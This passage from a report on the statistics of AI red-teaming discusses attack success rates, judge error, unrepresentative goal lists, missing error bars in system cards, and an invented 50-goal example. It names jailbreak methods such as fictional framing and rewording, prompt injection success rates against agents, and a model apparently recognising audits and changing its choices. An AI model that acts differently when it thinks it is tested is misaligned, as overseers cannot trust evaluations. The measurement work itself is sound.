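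In an informal manual review based on one author's judgement, the repeated requests succeeded for about 42% of goals. The model judge's figure was 50%, so the review suggests that most of the successes the judge counted were real.

### The number and arrangement of attempts

Even with the same judge, which attack looks stronger can depend on the testing procedure. In a follow-up on Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared fictional framing with an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. They first allowed one response per goal for fictional framing and five separate searches of up to five rounds each for rewording. They then allowed five responses for fictional framing and one search of up to five rounds for rewording.

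| Procedure | Fictional framing | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 50 (32%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Revised | 33 of 50 (66%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

Both differences would be highly significant in an unpaired z-test, with p-values of about 0.001 and less than 0.00001, but they are in opposite directions. Each result may be a good estimate for its own procedure, but neither shows that one attack is better in general. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of responses, because the revised procedure also removed four of the rewording attack's five starting points. It also didn't equalise total computation.

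Less visible settings matter too. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 HarmBench goals and five reasonable configurations, which differed in details such as message format and numerical precision. The share of goals with at least one success ranged from 71% to 85%. Some of that spread could be chance, since these are the lowest and highest of five results. Removing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, lowered the rate to 47%, which chance does not explain.

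### Which goals are on the list

An interval for the success rate across a population of goals assumes that the listed goals represent that population. An unrepresentative list can make the measured success rate too high or too low.

Ambiguous goals raise the success rate, because a model may answer them without breaking any rule. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, on which models complied with 31% to 52% without any attack. One prompt asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The study that introduced the list had concluded that OpenAI's models were especially vulnerable on political activities, with success rates above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten prompts in that category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable.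 If a model refused only the clear violation, the success rate would be 90%.

AdvBench has a milder version of this problem. Beyer and colleagues note that it includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They recommend limiting lists to content that most or all developers consider harmful, so that a comparison doesn't penalise a developer for choosing to allow something.

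Narrow wording can lower the rate. AdvBench prompts are mostly short English requests with repetitive structures. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench greatly overuse openly incriminating phrases, such as "commit identity theft", that even unskilled criminals would rarely type. A model may have learned to refuse the phrasing rather than the harmful act, and would then look safer on the list than it is in use.

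Undocumented subsets of public lists prevent readers from pairing results and can also shift the rate in either direction. According to Beyer and colleagues, researchers shorten lists to save computing time, to focus on harder examples or to remove poor prompts. A random cut only reduces precision, but keeping the harder examples changes what the rate estimates, and readers can't tell which happened without documentation.

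Kaur compared the wording and meaning of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with those of 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The two benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary traffic, and finding no failures on them doesn't put a limit on the harm rate in real use without further assumptions.

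Kaur acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because red-team prompts are supposed to differ from ordinary queries and these lists might still resemble what real attackers send. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Text similarity is also only indirect evidence, because two differently worded sets of prompts can have the same success rate.

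### Validity first or sampling error first

Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with systematic mismeasurement, and a larger sample cannot make a comparison valid if the rates measure different things. Miller's error bars, and the intervals that Bowyer and colleagues tested, address sampling error instead. Lee and colleagues point out that frameworks such as Miller's assume the judge's labels are true.

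These positions are compatible. Chouldechova and colleagues regard a significance test as a minimum for claims that go beyond the tested cases. Beyer and colleagues support Miller's call for error bars and, in the same paper, ask for human checks of judges. Kaur requires an adequate sample as well as representative prompts and robustness to new wording.

Whether to spend time and money on more goals or on human labels depends on the sizes of the sampling error and the judge's error. Suppose the true success rate is 20% and the judge's mistakes raise the expected rate to 25%. With 50 goals, Wilson's 95% interval would still contain the true rate in about 83% of studies, because it is wide. That share would fall to about 22% with 500 goals and to less than 0.1% with 2,000. At 50 goals, the judge's bias is slightly smaller than the standard error, so both deserve attention. At 500, human labels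 would help far more than extra goals.

Beyer and colleagues also argue for tolerating imperfect judges, because language is too ambiguous for perfect rules, automated scoring is the only practical method at scale, and other areas of machine learning have advanced despite flawed measures. Their argument is strongest when a judge makes similar errors on everything it compares, but the judge's errors differed between o1 and Claude.

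A team with few goals can often avoid relying on the judge. With one attempt on each of 50 goals, people can label every response. With 500 attempts and 25 flagged successes, they can check all 25 and a random 100 of the other 475. If those 100 contain no missed success, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of missed successes is 3.0%, or about 14 of the 475. Checking only the flagged responses would not be enough, because the judge could have missed a large number of successes compared with the 25 it flagged.

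Using human labels doesn't correct for an unrepresentative list of goals, and neither does adding goals from the same source. If the team can't obtain better goals, it should limit its claim to the ones it tested.

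## Surveys of published reports: missing error bars and the reasons for them

Even if a red team published no confidence interval, a reader can calculate one from the number of goals and the number of attempts and successes on each goal. Many published results lack at least one of these counts.

### Three reviews of current practice

Beyer and colleagues found that the lists researchers commonly use to test attacks contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that many studies use only part of a list. The six examples they cite used 40, 50, 50, 100, 100 and 159 prompts. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points with 40 prompts and 8 points with 159. They add that researchers rarely report uncertainty, and the only exception they name is the OpenAI study behind the comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

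Beyer and colleagues were arguing a position and chose the six papers to illustrate small samples. Two of the six are by members of their own team. The examples show that researchers publish results from 40 or 50 goals, but not how often they do so, and "rarely" is an informed judgement rather than a count.

Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures about leading AI models and found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. No result came with the information about dependence between attempts that a reader needs to interpret it. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the full audit to separate work. Nine documents are too few to rank developers or show a trend. The review dates from July 2026, so it does not cover the system cards published since.

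One of the nine, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, shows how much the unit of analysis matters. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five per prompt. If a case means a prompt with at least one harmful response, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response on this list was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

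In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 AI benchmark papers ran any statistical test. This is only indirect evidence about error bars in red teaming, because the papers cover benchmarks of all kinds and a paper can report error bars without running a test.

### What system cards disclose

Anthropic's recent cards contain much of what Kaur asks for. As VentureBeat reported, the February 2026 card breaks down prompt injection results by type of agent, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. For an agent operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

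Those last two percentages fit 11 and 8 successes out of 14, and 14 is the number of scenarios in Anthropic's computer-use test of September 2026. If the February test also had 14, the Clopper-Pearson intervals are 49% to 95% without safeguards and 29% to 82% with them. The apparent benefit of 21 percentage points would then be a difference of three scenarios. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.42, and even with the most favourable overlap between the two sets of results, McNemar's test gives 0.25. The safeguards may well help, but these results from 14 scenarios can't show that they do by this measure.

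A low success rate per attempt can hide successes concentrated in a few scenarios. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that Anthropic's June 2026 card gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt injection against Claude Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that test had 40 scenarios, as the September coding test did, the rates correspond to about 33 and 167 successes in 8,000 attempts. All the successes against either model could have come from a single scenario. The September card also gives the share of scenarios with at least one success, which helps show whether the successes are concentrated.

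Outside testers face the same limit. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute on 19 scenarios. The success rate was 0.1% for one attempt and near zero for 100. Even if no attack had succeeded in any scenario, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 14.6%.

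OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests. The improvement is large enough that it would be significant with only 50 requests per model, but the precision of the 91.5% depends on how many there were. If each request counted once and the requests were independent, Wilson's interval would run from 86.8% to 94.6% with 200 requests and from 90.2% to 92.6% with 2,000.

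Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, gives results of automated safety tests as changes in percentage points from an earlier model. Google DeepMind says these tests are neither human evaluations nor red teaming. A drop of one point could mean that a violation rate fell from 2% to 1%, which would halve the risk, or from 41% to 40%, which would hardly change it. The two drops also have different standard errors.

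| Test | Goals | Attempts per goal | Published result | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, held-out prompts | 328 | 5 | 4 prompts | An interval per prompt, but only a range per response |
| Claude Fable 5.1, computer use | 14 | 200 | 2 of 2,800 attempts, in 2 scenarios | Intervals for the one-shot and any-of-200 rates |
| Claude Mythos Preview, outside test | 19 | 1 and 100 | 0.1%, then near zero | A rough upper bound on the any-of-100 rate |
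| GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks | Not given with the result | Not given with the result | 91.5% refused | The size of the improvement |

Missing counts also affect automated audits, in which a model scores transcripts for signs of unwanted behaviour. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested and to let that affect a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In cheema's view, confusing wording and incomplete results leave the true prevalence unclear. The seven-point gap would be significant only with at least about 370 independent transcripts per model, and transcripts from the same scenario are not independent.

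### One standard error or 95%

When developers do plot error bars, they often extend them one standard error on either side of the estimate. In large samples, such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time. A 95% interval is nearly twice as wide. In the invented example with 25 successes in 500 attempts on 50 goals, the one-standard-error bar runs from 3.1% to 6.9%, and the 95% interval by the same method runs from 1.2% to 8.8%.

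The difference matters most when readers compare two error bars. If two bars of equal length just touch and each shows one standard error, an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is weak evidence of a difference. If the bars show 95% intervals instead, the p-value is about 0.006. A reader who doesn't know which kind of bar a chart uses can't tell these cases apart.

Arawjo found that most of the charts with error bars showed one standard error or had unclear labels. Google DeepMind gave standard errors for a mathematics system, and Scale AI called its bars only a "range". METR, which evaluates AI models independently, plotted clearly labelled 95% intervals. Arawjo happened to come across these charts rather than sampling them systematically, and they mostly concern capabilities.

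Anthropic labelled one set of bars "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that readers can't tell whether these are standard errors or confidence intervals. The phrase "within problems" also suggests that the resampling kept the problems fixed, in which case the bars would reflect randomness in the answers but not the choice of problems. A red team that used the same method would then get an interval that applies only to the goals on its list.

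### A paper that marks its missing intervals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, used eight public benchmarks and three models to test a defence that checks each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. They state that their main tables and tables for each type of attack give point estimates without confidence intervals, and that they don't claim that any differences in these tables are statistically significant. They record invalid runs and technical failures separately, so a crashed run doesn't count as a successful defence.

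Li and colleagues do give intervals for one experiment. An automated attacker had up to 50 runs at each of 30 goals and wrote new attacks in rounds of four, based on the results of earlier runs. It succeeded on 21 goals against the undefended agent (95% Wilson interval 52.1% to 83.3%) and on none against the defended one (0% to 11.4%). Li and colleagues correctly used the 30 goals as the denominator, because the runs were not independent. Counting all 1,500 runs against the defended agent would have given an upper limit of 0.26%.

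Their statement about the other tables is good practice, but it doesn't make the rankings in those tables reliable. They report in their abstract that the defence had strictly the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 columns. One of the 62 covers instructions hidden in web addresses, where the rate for one model was 7.14% with the defence and 14.29% without it. These percentages fit 3 and 6 successes in 42 cases. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.48, and McNemar's test can't give less than 0.25 however the cases overlap. The total of 62 gives this column the same weight as one in which the rate fell from 99.05% to 8.11%, a difference that chance can't explain.

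### Reasons for leaving intervals out

None of these reviews asked researchers why they had omitted error bars. Several reasons are plausible, and some of them are good ones.

The most practical reason is the amount of compute that attacks need. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one widely used attack takes 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the target model's network) per goal, or 12.8 million for 50 goals and 133 million for the 520 prompts of AdvBench. Another attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, needs less compute but still takes about 60,000 passes per goal, plus the judging.

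These costs justify using a short list but not leaving out the interval, which can be calculated from existing results and matters more when the list is short. Short lists can also raise the total cost of research. Beyer and colleagues point out that researchers must often rerun older methods on a new subset to make a fair comparison with an earlier paper. They suggest that the makers of public lists define small standard subsets in advance.

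Another reason is that red teams look for failures, and one reproducible failure proves that a model can produce something dangerous. The developer should fix it whether it happens in 5% of attempts or 0.05%. An interval would add nothing to that finding, and a team that spent its time estimating rates might find fewer failures. This argument works only if the team claims no more than that the failure exists. It doesn't cover rankings or clean results, which don't prove that failures are absent. In the summary of its June 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest result yet seen on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. That is a comparison of rates, so readers need to know how close the next model was.

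A very large effect, such as the difference between the two refusal rates for OpenAI's models, doesn't need an interval to show that it is real. Each rate still needs one if anyone wants to use it to predict how many attacks will succeed.

A red team may also care only about a fixed list of test cases. OpenAI, for example, retests its models on jailbreaks found in earlier testing to check that they no longer work. The list is then the whole population, so the choice of goals adds no uncertainty. If the model also gives the same response every time, the result has no sampling error. Li and colleagues rely on a similar argument when they say that the differences between versions of their defence apply only to the cases they tested. But a team that reasons this way has to limit its claims to the cases it tested. OpenAI, however, also describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks"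 than its predecessor, which readers will take to include jailbreaks that nobody has tested.

The most serious objection to reporting an interval is that it can give a false impression of precision. If a judge wrongly counts many failures as successes, a 95% interval may almost never contain the true rate, so someone could reasonably prefer a plain percentage. In practice, though, readers tend to be overconfident already. According to Arawjo, people treat bars of one standard error as almost certain to contain the true value, and a percentage without bars gives them even less reason for doubt. With 50 goals, sampling error is also often as large as the judge's bias, so leaving it out hides a major part of the uncertainty. It is better to label the interval as sampling error only and publish a human check of the judge next to it.

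Arawjo also describes experiments by Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher in which people drew more accurate conclusions from error bars that faded gradually beyond the 95% limits than from bars with a sharp end, which encourage all-or-nothing thinking. These results support using better charts, but a red team with only two or three rates can print the limits in the text.

### Recommendations and templates

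Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) summarises Miller's paper in five recommendations: report standard errors, cluster them when questions are related, reduce the randomness in answers, compare models question by question, and calculate power before running a test. The summary also recommends that developers publish the difference between two models with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores. On popular capability tests, that correlation is between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models. If the two models' scores have equal variance, comparing them question by question therefore reduces the number of questions needed by 30% to 70%.

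Most of this advice suits red teams, but the standard error is zero when no attack succeeds, which wrongly suggests there is no uncertainty. Averaging several answers per question also can't replace an any-of-k rate, which is the share of goals where at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, to be completed for each model and each category of harm. The fields include the exact counts, the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within clusters, upper bounds and the smallest difference the test could detect. They also include the success rate against a model known to be unsafe. Readers need this rate to interpret a clean result, but it isn't in Miller's recommendations.

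Kaur's argument that filling in the template mostly means reporting what developers already know is true of the counts, but the template also includes success rates against acceptable models, results on new types of attack and the similarity of the prompts to real use. A developer with ten categories of harm would have 220 fields to fill in for every model. The counts are the best place to start, because readers can calculate most of the statistical fields from them.

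A red team should also state whether its interval applies only to the listed goals or to all similar ones, a distinction Keller and colleagues draw in their report for NIST.

### Clopper-Pearson intervals for clustered attempts

Kaur advises evaluators to calculate the Clopper-Pearson interval from the nominal counts rather than the effective sample size, because the interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is usually a fraction. Where clustering matters, Kaur also recommends a second interval from a method that models the dependence, such as a beta-binomial model.

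The 50-goal example shows when this advice works. Its 500 attempts have an effective sample size of about 127.

| Method | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, 25 of 500 attempts | One-shot | 3.3% to 7.3% |
| Clustered standard error | One-shot | 1.2% to 8.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson, effective sample size of 127 | One-shot | 1.9% to 10.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 10 of 50 goals | Any-of-10 | 10% to 34% |

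The "exact" interval, calculated from the 500 attempts, is only about half as wide as it should be for the population of goals. Such intervals would contain the true one-shot rate in roughly 70% of studies instead of 95%. For the 50 listed goals alone, the interval is slightly wider than necessary, since the proper one is 3.4% to 6.6%.

The interval calculated from the 50 goals is valid if the goals were drawn at random, however similar the attempts on each goal are, but it estimates the any-of-10 rate. Kaur's template defines the sample size as the number of independent trials, and in the Claude 2 example Kaur treats the prompt as the unit. But a team that reads "nominal sample size" as the number of attempts will get an interval that is much too narrow, and the word "exact" will make it look trustworthy.

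Kaur is right that an effective sample size doesn't give an exact interval, since it depends on a correlation estimated from the same 50 goals. But the beta-distribution formula for the limits accepts fractions, and survey statisticians use it this way for clustered samples. The resulting interval, 1.9% to 10.4%, is far closer to the truth than the one that treats the 500 attempts as independent. Unlike an interval based on the clustered standard error, it also extends further above the estimate than below it, as an interval for a low rate should. When no attempt succeeds, the correlation can't be estimated, so the team should use the number of goals as the sample size instead.

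### A short report on the 50-goal example

A complete statistical report on the example fits in a small table. The results and the details of the goals and judge are invented.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Goals | 50 harmful requests written by the red team, not a random sample of real requests |
| Attempts | 10 per goal, each in a new conversation with the same wording; 500 in total, none excluded |
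| Successes by goal | 8, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 on ten goals; none on the other 40 |
| One-shot rate | 25 of 500 attempts (5.0%). 95% interval: 1.9% to 10.4% for similar goals (Clopper-Pearson with an effective sample size of 127), 3.4% to 6.6% for these 50 |
| Any-of-10 rate | 10 of 50 goals (20%). 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for similar goals: 10% to 34% |
| Judge | A language model. People confirmed all 25 successes and found no missed ones in a random 100 of the other 475 responses. Up to 14 missed successes remain plausible (one-sided 95% bound), which would raise the one-shot rate on these attempts to 7.8% |
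| Comparisons | None made. A second model tested on 50 other goals would need a one-shot rate of about 16% for an 80% chance of a significant difference, assuming equally similar attempts |
| Outside the test | Attackers who adapt to the model's replies, other languages, and subjects not on the list |
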